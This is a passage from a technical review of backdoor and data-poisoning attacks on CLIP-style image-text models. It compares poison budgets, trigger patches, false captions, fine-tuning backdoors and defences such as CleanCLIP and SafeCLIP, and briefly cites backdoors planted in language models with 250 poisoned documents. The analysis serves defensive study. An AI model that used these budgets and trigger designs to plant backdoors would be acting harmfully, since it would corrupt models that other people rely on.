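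The results of Saha and colleagues fit this idea. Their backdoor worked when they tested it with a linear classifier, but they had pasted the patch onto real pictures of the target class, so their models learned to associate the patch with how the class looks rather than how people describe it. This evidence is only suggestive, because their training methods, poison rates and patches all differed from those of Carlini and Terzis. The explanation also has to account for the targeted attack, which made both the probe and the zero-shot classifier fail. Perhaps a model that memorises one picture can move that picture's embedding all the way into the target class, whereas a patch shifts each new image's embedding only part of the way.

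Poisoning 0.01% of the data is enough to backdoor CLIP when it is used as a zero-shot classifier, but classifiers trained on its embeddings may be harder to attack. Summaries of the paper tend to omit this distinction. *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026), a review, reports that poisoning "less than 0.1%" of the data makes "downstream classifiers" link a trigger to any target label. The figure is correct but ten times higher than it needs to be, and the wording suggests that the backdoor carries over to any classifier built on the model.

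### The comparison with earlier attacks at 1%

Carlini and Terzis describe their poisoning rates as orders of magnitude lower than those of earlier backdoor attacks, which they say needed to poison 1% of the data on average. They cite two papers for this figure, but neither gives 1% as a minimum. Both papers are about attacks in which the poisoned images keep their correct labels or have no labels.

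One of them, *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018), describes a targeted attack rather than a backdoor. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues wanted a model to misclassify one chosen picture, such as a bird, as a dog. They blended a faint copy of the bird into pictures of dogs, then adjusted the pixels so that the network would represent each picture much as it represented the bird. The pictures still looked like dogs and kept the label "dog". With 50 of them, the attack succeeded about 60% of the time. The training set, CIFAR-10, has 50,000 images, so the poison rate was about 0.1%. This result should be compared with the three pairs used in the targeted attack on CLIP, not with the 300 used in the backdoor.

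In their main patch backdoor experiment, Saha and colleagues poisoned about 650 pictures, or 0.5% of a training set of about 130,000. Doubling the rate to 1% raised the share of patched test images that one method gave the target label from 9% to 34%. At 0.05%, the backdoor had almost no effect. So 1% fairly describes a strong attack in their setting. But 650 pictures are only about twice the 300 in CC3M, and most of the difference in rate comes from their smaller training set.

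They also attacked the full ImageNet training set of 1.3 million pictures by putting the patch on every Rottweiler, which poisoned about 1,300 pictures, or 0.1%. The resulting classifier labelled only about 2% of patched test images "Rottweiler", although it labelled many others as similar breeds. With a training set ten times as large, twice as many poisoned pictures had a weaker effect on the target label, so comparing counts isn't entirely fair either.

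The bigger problem is that Carlini and Terzis let their attacker write false captions. Truthful labels make an attack much harder, because the attacker can't attach the target label to whatever picture carries the trigger. According to *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024), backdoors with truthful labels generally need a higher poison rate and still succeed less often. A fairer benchmark is therefore an earlier backdoor that also used false labels, such as Chen and colleagues' sunglasses attack.

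| Attack | Labels on the poison | Poison count | Poison rate | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shafahi and colleagues, one chosen picture | truthful | 50 | 0.1% | about 60% |
| Saha and colleagues, patch | none (patch only on real pictures of the target class) | about 650 | 0.5% | 9% to 29%, depending on the training method |
| Chen and colleagues, sunglasses | false | 57 | about 0.01% | about 90% |
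| Carlini and Terzis, patch | false | 300 | 0.01% | 50% |

The gap disappears between the two attacks with false labels. Four years before the attack on CLIP, Chen and colleagues used about the same poison rate on an ordinary supervised model and succeeded more often. Their training program drew the same number of pictures of each person in every epoch, so the poison could appear more often in training than its share of the data. For a person with an average number of pictures, about 10 of the 115,470 pictures in an epoch would be poisoned, which is again close to 0.01%. For a person with only 100 pictures, the rate would be about 0.03%.

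Their attack did have other advantages. Sunglasses cover much more of a small face picture than the checkerboard covers of a CLIP image, and their model trained for 450 epochs instead of 30. So we can't conclude that CLIP is harder to backdoor than a supervised model, but the table gives no reason to think it is a hundred times easier. Carlini and Terzis write in their conclusion that their attacks need 100 times less modification than attacks on "fully supervised training". This is true only in comparison with attackers who must keep the labels truthful.

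The comparison is still reasonable because it is between what an outside attacker would need in each case. People usually check the labels in a supervised dataset, so an outsider has to make the poisoned images look correctly labelled. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) notes that most backdoor attacks use mislabelled examples and therefore assume access to the labelling process. Chen and colleagues, for instance, considered an insider on the team that collects the data. CLIP's captions come from the web and nobody reviews them before training, so it is realistic to assume that an attacker can supply false ones without such access.

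It doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the false captions and how much from CLIP's training method. To separate the two, researchers would have to keep the method fixed and change only the captions. Some of the 2025 reruns do this by planting backdoors in CLIP with truthful captions.

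## Varying the corpus, the model and the patch: the 2021 ablations

The 50% success rate with 300 poisoned pictures holds for one corpus, one network and one patch. Carlini and Terzis tested how much the attack depends on each by running ablations, experiments that change one part of the setup at a time. The most important ablation for poison budgets varies the corpus size, because it bears on whether an attacker needs a certain number of poisoned pairs or a certain share of the data. For all the ablations, they replaced the attack success rate with their own measure, the backdoor z-score. Their plot captions still use the term "attack success rate", so the results are easy to misquote.

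### From a success rate to a z-score

The change was made because training enough models for the ablations was too expensive. The main backdoor experiment used 32 models for each budget, but the ablations used only eight per setting. Eight yes-or-no outcomes give a very imprecise success rate. If an attack works on four of the eight models, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 22% to 78%. Labels also miss partial effects. A model that moves patched pictures most of the way towards the target label, without changing any labels, gets the same 0% as a model unaffected by the patch.

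The z-score detects such partial effects, and it needs neither labels nor the text encoder. The similarity of two random pictures *u* and *v* is the inner product ⟨*f*(*u*), *f*(*v*)⟩, where *f* is the image encoder. In the model that Carlini and Terzis plot, pairs of ordinary pictures have a similarity of about 0.1, and the values for many pairs closely follow a normal curve. Pasting the patch onto both pictures hardly changes their similarity if the model isn't sensitive to the patch, but raises it towards 1 if the model has learned to put everything with the patch in one region of the embedding space.

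The rise is hard to interpret on its own, because a rise of 0.2 means little in a model whose ordinary similarities already vary by that much. Dividing by the standard deviation of the ordinary similarities corrects for this:

$$z=\frac{\mu_{\text{patched}}-\mu_{\text{ordinary}}}{\sigma_{\text{ordinary}}}$$

Here μ is the average similarity over pairs of pictures, with or without the patch, and σ is the standard deviation of the similarity over pairs without it.

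### The printed formula divides by the variance

The definition that Carlini and Terzis print has the variance, σ², in place of σ. Their own numbers show that this is a slip. With 0.01% of the data poisoned, two patched pictures have an average similarity of 0.78, and they describe the gap to the ordinary 0.1 as "five standard deviations". That gives

$$\sigma=\frac{0.78-0.10}{5}=0.136,\qquad \sigma^2\approx 0.0185$$

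Dividing the gap by the variance would produce a score of 0.68/0.0185, or about 37. The highest score they quote anywhere is 5.9.

The scores must come from dividing by the standard deviation, even though the formula divides by the variance. If the 5 came from dividing by the variance, the variance would be 0.136 and the standard deviation 0.37, so the gap would be only 1.8 standard deviations. If similarities were normally distributed with that standard deviation, about one ordinary pair in 30 would be at least as similar as two patched pictures, and 0.7% of pairs would have a similarity above 1, which is impossible for a cosine. Dividing by the variance would also make a poor measure, because doubling every similarity would halve the score, whereas a true z-score would stay the same.

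The slip matters to anyone comparing scores between papers. *Rickrolling the Artist* (2022) describes backdoors in the text encoder of the image generator Stable Diffusion, with an unusual character in the prompt as the trigger. It adapts the z-score to pairs of prompts and keeps the variance in the denominator. A clean encoder scores 0.39 and a backdoored one about 102, which looks twenty times as strong as the 5 from 2021. But if *g* is the gap between the two average similarities and *g*/σ² = 102, then

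$$\frac{g}{\sigma}=\sqrt{102\,g}$$

The gap can't be much more than 1, so a score of 102 corresponds to at most about ten standard deviations.

### What a high score leaves open

A high z-score means that patched pictures cluster together, but the cluster may be far from the text the attacker chose. If the attacker wanted "banana" and every patched picture landed near the text for "pineapple", the z-score would be high even though the attack success rate would be zero.

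Carlini and Terzis treat the z-score as a direct measure of attack success with less variance. They support this with a plot showing that the probability of two ImageNet pictures sharing a label rises exponentially with their similarity. This is reasonable evidence that clustered pictures get the same label, but it comes from ordinary pictures and doesn't show which label patched ones get. Their main experiment also shows that the z-score doesn't strictly determine attack success. A model has only one z-score for a given patch, whichever classifier uses its embeddings, yet they found that the backdoor could fool the zero-shot classifier and fail against the linear probe.

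Still, clustering is good indirect evidence of a backdoor. The poisoned pictures share only the patch and the topic of their captions, so a cluster would most naturally form at the target label. The patch alone doesn't cause clustering. When it was placed at random positions in 75 poisoned pictures, the score stayed near zero, even though the test pictures also carried the patch.

The score also has a ceiling, because similarity can't exceed 1. With the values above, the maximum score is (1 − 0.1)/0.136, or about 6.6. At a poison rate of 0.01%, the score was about 5 and the success rate was 50%. If the two measures rise together, all success rates between 50% and 100% must correspond to scores between about 5 and 6.6, so two settings that both score around 5 could have quite different success rates.

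The denominator also comes from the poisoned model, so a change in how that model treats ordinary inputs can move the score. *Rickrolling the Artist* normally trains the encoder with a term that keeps its behaviour on ordinary prompts unchanged. Without that term, the average score jumped from 102 to 525, while the similarity between triggered prompts and their target rose only from 0.89 to 0.99. The encoder also became useless, with ImageNet accuracy of about 2% instead of 69%. Most of the jump therefore probably comes from changes on ordinary prompts rather than from a better backdoor. Nothing so drastic happened in the 2021 ablations, but a model trained on 50,000 pairs is much worse than one trained on 3 million, and the two may spread out ordinary pictures differently.

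### Shrinking the corpus

Training on corpora larger than CC3M would have taken too much compute for these experiments, so Carlini and Terzis used smaller ones, down to 50,000 pairs. They kept the number of poisoned images fixed at 300 or 75 and trained eight models for each setting.

With 300 poisoned images, the score stayed almost constant as the training set grew from 50,000 pairs to 3 million. With 75, it stayed high up to a million pairs but fell at 2 million and 3 million, the only statistically significant change found.

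| Poisoned images | Training pairs | Poison rate | How often a poisoned image appears | Backdoor z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 50,000 | 0.6% | about 6 per batch | high |
| 300 | 3 million | 0.01% | one in 10 batches | high |
| 75 | 1 million | 0.0075% | one in 13 batches | high |
| 75 | 2 million | 0.00375% | one in 26 batches | lower |
| 75 | 3 million | 0.0025% | one in 39 batches | lower (about 2.5) |

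The rates and frequencies in the table follow from the corpus sizes and the batch size of 1,024. All the runs last 30 epochs, so 75 poisoned images appear 2,250 times in training whatever the size of the corpus. A larger corpus only adds more ordinary training between appearances. But 75 images don't work as well in 3 million pairs as in 1 million, so the total number of appearances isn't all that matters.

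Carlini and Terzis infer that there is a threshold: as long as the attacker has inserted the poison "enough", the corpus can grow without weakening the attack. On this reading, the number of poisoned pairs determines the attack's success until they become too sparse. Forgetting is a plausible mechanism, since below some density ordinary batches would weaken the backdoor faster than poisoned ones strengthen it.

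But the data fit two readings of "enough". It could be a count somewhere between 75 and 300, above which corpus size stops mattering. It could also be a rate somewhere between 0.00375% and 0.0075%, above which the score levels off regardless of the count. Every setting in the table at 0.0075% or above has a high score, and every setting at 0.00375% or below has a lower one.

If the rate rule holds, the results for 75 images suggest that the score for 300 images should start to fall somewhere between 4 and 8 million pairs. The experiment stopped at 3 million, with that score still flat. A run with 300 images in 12 million pairs would be a good test of the rule, since its poison rate would be 0.0025%, the same as for 75 images in 3 million.

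In a corpus of 400 million pairs, a threshold between 0.00375% and 0.0075% would mean 15,000 to 30,000 poisoned images, while a fixed-count threshold would still be below 300. Carlini and Terzis conclude that scaling up the dataset doesn't prevent the attack, but they have shown this only up to 3 million pairs, by starting there and scaling down.

Shrinking the corpus also shortens training. Thirty epochs take about 88,000 batches on 3 million pairs but only about 1,500 on 50,000. A model trained so briefly is unlikely to classify ordinary pictures well, so an attacker would have little interest in a backdoor in it. The z-score doesn't reflect this, because it doesn't depend on whether the model labels pictures correctly. The results between 1 and 3 million pairs are more informative, and the score for 75 images decreases over that range.

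### Evidence from later work on count and rate

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied the poison count and the corpus size separately for a CLIP-style model. (Bansal and colleagues tested corpus size for CleanCLIP in 2023.) The closest is an experiment by Yao and colleagues, who attack through the captions. They kept the poison rate fixed and varied the corpus size, using data from CC3M and YFCC. Success did not depend on the rate alone, since it rose quickly as the corpus grew until there were enough poisoned pairs, then levelled off.

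They take this as support for what they call the quantity-driven hypothesis of Carlini and Terzis. The result does count against the idea that only the poisoning rate matters, at least when there are few poisoned pairs. But the poison count and the corpus grow together in this design, so it can't show whether a fixed count keeps working as clean data is added. A larger corpus also means more training steps at the same number of epochs, and a model that has learned more about ordinary pictures and captions may be easier to mislead for that reason alone. Together, the two experiments suggest that an attack needs both a minimum number of poisoned pairs and a minimum density, but they don't establish either figure.

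*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor in language models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Using 100 documents wasn't enough. The main comparison increased model size and data together, and larger models learn from fewer examples, so the result may not hold for a CLIP model of fixed size trained on more and more pairs.

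Adding clean data can sometimes strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on handwritten digits. The training set included 500 poisoned pictures of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the false label 7, as well as correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When they put the patch on new pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the network labelled 9.8% of them as 7. When they added 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training set, the figure rose to 60.5%.

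Their explanation is that, in the poisoned pictures alone, the false label could belong to either the patch or the shapes of the digits. The clean pictures show the same shapes with different labels, which leaves the patch as the best predictor. The clean pictures in a CLIP corpus provide the same contrast, and even 50,000 pairs probably contain plenty of it, so this effect is unlikely to have shaped the 2021 curves much. But it means a flat curve could combine two opposing effects of adding clean data.

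### Small models resist, larger ones don't

Carlini and Terzis also varied the size of the network, again only downwards from their standard model of about 30 million parameters.

| Parameters | Backdoor z-score across training runs |
|---|---|
| 1 million | never a successful backdoor |
| 5 million | from 0.3 to 5.4 |
| 30 million | from 5.1 to 5.9 |

The paper doesn't state how many images were poisoned in this experiment. The scores above 5 suggest 300, since 75 poisoned images in 3 million pairs gave only about 2.5. If ordinary similarities are spread as widely in the largest network as in the plotted model, its range of scores corresponds to an average similarity of 0.79 to 0.90 between patched images.

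Small models probably resist the backdoor because their few parameters are taken up by patterns that recur throughout the corpus, leaving too little capacity to learn a patch that appears on one picture in ten thousand. The larger models were also more accurate, so shrinking the network to avoid a backdoor would reduce accuracy. The result also means that a failed attack on a small model is weak evidence that the poison budget was too low. It gives some reason to expect that networks with more than 30 million parameters need no more poison than the 30-million-parameter model, though the experiment didn't include any.

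In models with 5 million parameters, the same poisoning had almost no effect in one run and produced a nearly full-strength backdoor in another, so a mean score of, say, 3 might not describe any of the models. The score of 2.5 for 75 images in 3 million pairs could likewise mean that every model learned a weak backdoor, or that some learned a strong one and the others none.

### How the position and size of the patch change the budget

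Carlini and Terzis compared placing the patch in the upper left corner, as in their main experiment, with placing it at random positions. They tested both methods at five poison rates between 0.0025% and 0.05%, or 75 to 1,500 images, and trained eight models for each rate and method, 80 in total.

Carlini and Terzis expected a patch in a fixed corner to be easier to learn than one placed at random, and with few poisoned images it was. With 75 images, the fixed corner gave a score of 2.5 and random placement a score near zero. Above roughly 300 images, random placement worked much better, and additional images helped the fixed corner only "marginally". That description seems inconsistent with a rise from 2.5 at 75 images to about 5 at 300, unless the plot with the similarity of 0.78 comes from models with random placement. They call the improvement from random placement "orders of magnitude",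 but the score has a ceiling of about 6.6, so a factor that large is possible only in comparison with the near-zero score at 75 images.

The paper doesn't explain the reversal. Perhaps a model trained with the patch in only one corner learns a feature tied to that corner, which takes few examples but never becomes very strong. With random positions, the model has to learn to recognise the checkerboard anywhere, which takes more examples and produces a more general feature. The test results fit this idea. Models trained with the fixed corner scored lower when the patch appeared elsewhere, whereas the patch's position at test time made no difference to models trained with random placement.

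The number of poisoned images a backdoor needs therefore depends on where the trigger has to work. The 75-image result applies to a patch in the same corner during training and testing. A trigger that works anywhere in a picture needs more, probably around 300 images or above in this setting. The 50% success rate came from 300 images with the patch in a fixed corner. Fixed and random placement work about equally well near that number, so random placement would probably not have achieved that rate with far fewer images.

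To test patch size, they poisoned 0.0025% of the data, or 75 images. A 2 × 2 pixel patch had no effect. The attack began to work at 4 × 4 pixels, or 0.03% of a 224 × 224 image, and became significantly stronger by 16 × 16. Larger patches brought no significant improvement, and at 32 × 32, or 2% of the image, the score may have begun to fall. Enlarging the usual 16 × 16 checkerboard therefore doesn't compensate for having few poisoned images. They tested patch size only with 75 poisoned images, so it is unknown how many more a 4 × 4 patch would need to match a 16 × 16 one, or whether a 2 × 2 patch would work with enough of them.

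## The CleanCLIP reruns: 75 poisoned images, and a backdoor added by fine-tuning

In the 2021 ablations, 75 images with a randomly placed patch had almost no effect on models trained on 3 million pairs. In 2023, Bansal and colleagues also pasted a patch at random positions on 75 images in CC3M, and their model labelled 95% of patched test images "banana". They measured this before applying CleanCLIP, the defence they were testing, and it shows that a backdoor can work with a quarter of the 300 images used in the 2021 headline result.

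### Five models, each trained once

Bansal and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 and a text Transformer from scratch. They chose random images from the corpus, pasted a 16 × 16 pixel square of random noise onto each, and replaced its caption with one such as "a photo of a banana". The table gives the share of patched ImageNet images that each model labelled "banana".

| Poisoned images | Training pairs | Poison rate | Attack success rate |
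|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 3 million | 0.0025% | 95.26% |
| 300 | 3 million | 0.01% | 98.1% |
| 1,500 | 3 million | 0.05% | 99.94% |
| 1,500 | 1.5 million | 0.1% | 98.85% |
| 1,500 | 500,000 | 0.3% | 99.73% |

Their text once gives the result for 1,500 images in 3 million pairs as 99.26%, but the tables all have 99.94%.

Each percentage comes from a single model, so it is a poor guide to how another training run would turn out, even though the sampling error is at most about 0.2 percentage points. The corpus-size results give a hint of how much training runs differ. Success was lower at 1.5 million pairs than at either 500,000 or 3 million, and neither the poison count nor the poison rate can explain that. Differences of about a point therefore probably come from chance in training, and part of the three-point gap between 75 and 300 images might too.

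Success stayed near 99% as the poison rate fell from 0.3% to 0.05%. The 2021 threshold can be read as a count between 75 and 300 images or as a rate between 0.00375% and 0.0075%. All three budgets are well above both ranges, so they don't help to decide between the two readings. The 75-image model is more informative, because its backdoor worked even though its budget is too small on either reading. The threshold must therefore depend on how the victim trains the model or how the attacker builds the poison. Bansal and colleagues tried nothing below 75 images, so the minimum for 95% success in their setting could be much lower.

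The CleanCLIP paper also compares false captions with truthful ones under the same training method. For the truthful version, the patch was pasted onto 1,500 images whose original captions contained the word "banana", and the captions were left unchanged. The attack succeeded 83.58% of the time, compared with 99.94% with false captions. Truthful captions therefore weaken the attack at this budget, but most patched images still get the wrong label. The paper tests only 1,500 images, so it is unknown how many more a truthful attacker would need to match the false-caption result.

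Triggers other than the noise patch also work with 1,500 poisoned images. Faint noise over the whole image had a 99.45% success rate, and slight warping had 99.17%. In *Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, Hossain, Sajeeda and colleagues (2025) report success rates from 94.17% to 99.99% for three more models trained on CC3M with 1,500 poisoned images and other triggers. Their result for the ordinary patch is 99.94%, the same as in 2023 to the second decimal, although they name "umbrella" as the target label instead of "banana". It is safer not to count that result as an independent replication.

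The CleanCLIP defence fine-tunes a poisoned model on 100,000 clean pairs, with an added loss that compares each image and each caption with altered copies of itself. It cut the attack's success rate to 2.38% for the model with 75 poisoned images, 3.66% for 300 and 7.7% for 1,500.

Other researchers sometimes credit the 75-image result to the wrong paper. *Effective Backdoor Mitigation in Vision-Language Models Depends on the Pre-training Objective* (2023) attributes a success rate of at least 80% with 75 of 3 million pairs to Carlini and Terzis, who reported only z-scores for 75 images. Huang and colleagues cite Carlini and Terzis's 2021 paper as showing that a poisoning rate of 0.01% is enough for a patch backdoor on a ResNet-50, which is true only if a 50% success rate is enough.

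### Why 300 images gave 50% in 2021 and 98% here

Both groups poisoned 300 images in CC3M and trained a ResNet-50, but they differed in almost everything else.

| | Carlini and Terzis | Bansal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Captions on the poisoned images | existing captions that name the target label | captions such as "a photo of a banana" |
| Patch | checkerboard, upper left corner | random noise, random position |
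| Batch size | 1,024 | 128 |
| Epochs | 30 | 64 |
| Optimizer | momentum SGD | AdamW |
| Training steps | about 88,000 | about 1.5 million |
| Times the model sees each poisoned image | 30 | 64 |
| Models trained with 300 poisoned images | 32 | 1 |

Luck could explain part of the gap. If the 2021 backdoor worked fully in half of the 32 models and failed in the rest, a single new model made with the same method would have an even chance of scoring close to 100%.

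The 75-image result is unlikely to be luck, though. In 2021, eight models trained with 75 randomly placed patches had an average z-score near zero. If one had learned a strong backdoor, with a score of 5, and none of the others had scored below zero, the average would have been at least about 0.6. So a strong backdoor was rare or absent in that setting, yet Bansal and colleagues got one in their only attempt. Something in their setup probably made the attack easier.

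The captions are an obvious possible explanation. Bansal and colleagues gave their poisoned images captions of the same form as the test prompts. Carlini and Terzis avoided this for their backdoor. The web captions they used in 2021 mentioned the target label among other things, so those captions may have pulled the patched images towards a looser group of texts.

Captions can make a large difference even when the number of poisoned images is fixed. In *BadCLIP++*, Liang, Jing and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors by fine-tuning a pretrained CLIP model with 1,500 poisoned images. One attack with an optimized patch succeeded 98.81% of the time when the new captions simply described the target, but 63.22% of the time when they inserted the target phrase into each image's original caption. The change of wording alone reduced the attack's success rate by more than a third. This isn't quite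 the same as the difference between the 2021 and 2023 captions, since part of each mixed caption still described the actual picture.

The amount of training also differed. The number of steps is the number of pairs times the number of epochs, divided by the batch size:

$$\frac{3{,}000{,}000\times 30}{1{,}024}\approx 88{,}000,\qquad \frac{3{,}000{,}000\times 64}{128}=1{,}500{,}000$$

Bansal and colleagues thus made 17 times as many updates to their model. Most of the difference comes from the smaller batches, which give eight times as many steps per epoch. But over the whole of training, 300 poisoned images appeared only about twice as often, 19,200 times in 2023 compared with 9,000 in 2021.

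It is hard to tell from these numbers whether small batches help the attacker. A poisoned pair makes up 1/128 of a small batch and 1/1,024 of a large one, so it has more influence on a small batch's update. But only about one small batch in 78 contains a poisoned pair, compared with one large batch in ten, so more clean updates fall between the poisoned ones. Both models saw about 10,000 clean pairs for each poisoned one. The effect of longer training is easier to interpret, because a model has more opportunity to learn rare patterns in 64 passes through the same data than in 30.

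The optimizer might matter too. AdamW divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. Parameters that matter mainly for the patch would usually have small gradients, so a poisoned image could change them by a relatively large amount. Momentum SGD lacks this scaling, so a rare pattern may affect the model less.

The target label is another possibility. Bansal and colleagues always used "banana", which may be an easy target, since the success of Saha and colleagues' attacks varied widely between target classes.

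No experiment isolates the cause of the gap. To find it, researchers would have to start from the 2021 setup, change one thing at a time, beginning with the captions, and train several models for each change. The cause matters for estimating the minimum number of poisoned images, because the attacker chooses the captions and the patch, while the victim chooses the batch size, the number of epochs and the optimizer. If captions explain most of the gap, an attacker who can guess the prompts may well succeed with 75 images, but if the training setup does, the same images could work against one victim and fail against another.

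### A backdoor added by fine-tuning

A model trained on 3 million pairs labels only about 19% of ImageNet images correctly. To test their defence on a more useful model, Bansal and colleagues took the ResNet-50 that OpenAI had trained on 400 million pairs and fine-tuned it (continued its training) for five epochs on 500,000 pairs from CC3M. Of these pairs, 1,500 had the noise patch and a banana caption.

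The backdoored model gave the target label to 94.6% of patched images. Its accuracy on ordinary images fell from 59.6% to 58.4%. Some or all of that drop may come from the fine-tuning rather than the poison, since CC3M is smaller than OpenAI's training corpus and differs from it. CleanCLIP reports no model fine-tuned on the same data without poison, so the two effects can't be separated.

It is tempting to describe this as 1,500 poisoned pairs in 400 million. Hossain and colleagues, who include the same result in their comparison, even call the model "the 400-million-poisoned clip". The choice of denominator changes the poison rate by a factor of 800:

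$$\frac{1{,}500}{500{,}000}=0.3\%,\qquad \frac{1{,}500}{400{,}000{,}000}=0.000375\%$$

The correct rate is 0.3%, because all 1,500 poisoned pairs were among the 500,000 used for fine-tuning. OpenAI had finished training on the other 400 million pairs before the attack began. The fine-tuning data contained one poisoned pair for every 332 clean ones. If the same 1,500 pairs had been scattered through the original corpus, the ratio would have been one to about 267,000.

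The order of training also matters. The poison came last, so no clean training followed that might have weakened the backdoor. In *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025) planted a similar backdoor in another CLIP model by fine-tuning, then trained the model on 100,000 clean pairs with the ordinary CLIP loss. The attack's success rate fell from 84.48% to 13.72%. The clean training had the advantage of a learning rate ten times as high as the poisoning, but the result still shows that a backdoor added at the end can fade quickly. By contrast, when Bansal and colleagues gave similar clean training to their CC3M model, which had been trained from the start on data that included 1,500 poisoned images, the success rate barely changed, from 99.94% to 99.8%.

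The fine-tuning result therefore does not show how much poison it takes to backdoor a model during pretraining on 400 million pairs. It is relevant to people who fine-tune a public model on data that an attacker can influence. It also matters to anyone who downloads a model from an untrusted source, but an attacker who fine-tunes and uploads a model controls all the fine-tuning data and can use as many poisoned pairs as they like.

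### The same setting in 2025 and 2026

Later researchers reused this setup, with 1,500 poisoned images among 500,000 CC3M pairs and "banana" as the target. Abdelraheem and colleagues trained for ten epochs instead of five and used two vision transformers, networks that cut an image into square tiles before processing it. Liang and colleagues went back to OpenAI's ResNet-50. The table gives the results for a plain patch.

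| Study | Model | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 94.6% | 59.6%, 58.4% |
| Liang and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 97.00% | 59.69%, 58.67% |
| Abdelraheem and colleagues | ViT-B/32 | 84.48% | 63.34%, 61.69% |
| Abdelraheem and colleagues | ViT-L/14 | 99.93% | 75.55%, 74.89% |

The two ResNet-50 results are close, which suggests that the attack is fairly reproducible at this rate. Abdelraheem and colleagues found similar consistency when they fine-tuned only the image encoder on labelled pictures, 3% of which were poisoned. Across four random seeds, the patch's success rate varied by less than a percentage point on each of three datasets. The 3% rate isn't comparable with the budgets for image-caption pairs, but the small spread suggests that a single fine-tuning run is more trustworthy than a single run from scratch.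 All the fine-tuning runs start from the same finished model, so there is less room for chance.

The larger transformer, ViT-L/14, was easier to backdoor than ViT-B/32. This fits the 2021 finding that small networks resist the attack, but tile size could also explain it. ViT-B/32 divides the image into tiles of 32 × 32 pixels, so the patch covers at most a quarter of one tile, while ViT-L/14's tiles of 14 × 14 pixels are smaller than the patch. Consistent with this explanation, faint noise over the whole image succeeded 99.67% of the time on ViT-B/32, so that model could learn a backdoor without general difficulty.

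Liang and colleagues also developed a stronger attack, BadCLIP++, which reached a 99.99% success rate with the same 1,500 images and lowered clean accuracy from 59.69% to 58.92%. It uses an optimized pattern resembling a QR code and selects which images to poison. The full version also adds terms to the training loss, so the attacker must control training. Without those terms, its success rate was still 98.92%.

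None of this shows that BadCLIP++ needs fewer poisoned images than a plain patch. At 0.3%, the plain patch already succeeds 97% of the time, which leaves almost no room for improvement. Testing this would require lowering the number of poisoned images until the plain patch fails and seeing whether BadCLIP++ still works. The BadCLIP++ paper describes its poison rates as "extremely low", but 0.3% is 120 times the rate at which 75 images worked in CC3M.

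They do test rates from 0.2% to 1%, but in that experiment the backdoor serves as a watermark that lets an owner recognise a copied model. The figures are detection rates, not attack success rates, so the 90.31% at 0.2% isn't evidence that an attack needs fewer poisoned images.

Their comparison with other attacks does show that success depends on the method as well as the number of poisoned images. With 1,500 poisoned images each, a method that hides a different faint pattern in every image succeeded 50.28% of the time, and another, called MABA, succeeded 33.49% of the time. An adaptation of Yang and colleagues' class-to-class poisoning reached 2.86%, though they hadn't designed the original around a trigger. Someone who had tried only these methods might have concluded that a 0.3% poisoning rate is too low for a reliable backdoor.

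### Whether the backdoor reaches a linear probe

All the success rates so far are for zero-shot classification. In 2021, Carlini and Terzis found that a linear probe could resist a backdoor that fooled the zero-shot classifier. The later results show that whether a probe resists depends on how the attacker plants the backdoor.

Bansal and colleagues trained a linear probe on clean ImageNet images, using the image encoder from their CC3M model, which had been trained with 1,500 poisoned images. The backdoor still worked 89.81% of the time, so a linear probe does not always protect against one. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 with the same number of poisoned images. On that model, the plain patch worked 97.00% of the time against the zero-shot classifier but only 0.19% of the time against an ImageNet probe.

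The poisoning could have moved patched images close to the text about bananas but not to photographs of bananas, as may have happened in 2021. Training from scratch might change the embeddings more thoroughly than fine-tuning does. Bansal and colleagues measured how far the trigger moved an image's embedding in one of their CC3M models, where the trigger was faint noise over the whole image. From the distances they report, the average similarity between an image and its triggered version was about 0.19, compared with 0.8 in a model trained without poison, so the trigger had replaced most of what the embedding normally captures.

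BadCLIP++ tests this explanation more directly, because Liang and colleagues optimize its trigger to bring patched images close to the average embedding of real banana photographs. With that trigger, the ImageNet probe gave the target label to 87.43% of patched images, compared with 0.19% for the plain patch. Both attacks used 1,500 poisoned images, so the difference must come from the attack's design, though the trigger may not explain all of it because the attacks differ in other ways too.

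## Many chosen images at once in one million pairs: RoCLIP, SafeCLIP and ToxicTextCLIP

CleanCLIP removes a backdoor after training. RoCLIP and SafeCLIP, two other defences from 2023, change the training itself so that the poison doesn't take effect, and they cover targeted poisoning as well as backdoors. The researchers also trained undefended models for comparison, which provide new evidence on how much poison an attack needs. In November 2025, Yao and colleagues used a similar setup to test ToxicTextCLIP, a method that strengthens targeted poisoning by improving the captions. All three studies trained on one million pairs, and SafeCLIP and ToxicTextCLIP used far more poison per image than the 3 pairs in 3 million used in 2021.

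### Fifteen of sixteen images

Every few epochs, RoCLIP matches each image with the most similar caption in a large random pool instead of its own caption. This breaks the link between a poisoned image and its false captions. Without the defence, targeted poisoning succeeded 93.75% of the time (exactly 15/16) and a backdoor 78% of the time.

SafeCLIP first trains the two encoders separately, so that similar images cluster together and so do similar captions. It then applies the CLIP loss only to pairs whose image and caption already match fairly well, and gradually adds more pairs. *Better Safe than Sorry* (Yang, Mirzasoleiman and Gao, 2023) tested this method by training a ResNet-50 from scratch for 32 epochs on a million random pairs from CC3M. The 16 target images came from the CC3M validation set, and each was given a random ImageNet class as its target label. The false captions came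 from the training set.

The undefended model gave 15 of the 16 images their target labels both when each image had 100 poisoned pairs and when each had 500. The attack had therefore probably levelled off by 100 pairs, and neither number is likely to be close to the minimum needed. The 95% Wilson interval for 15 out of 16 is 72% to 99%, and all 16 images shared one training run.

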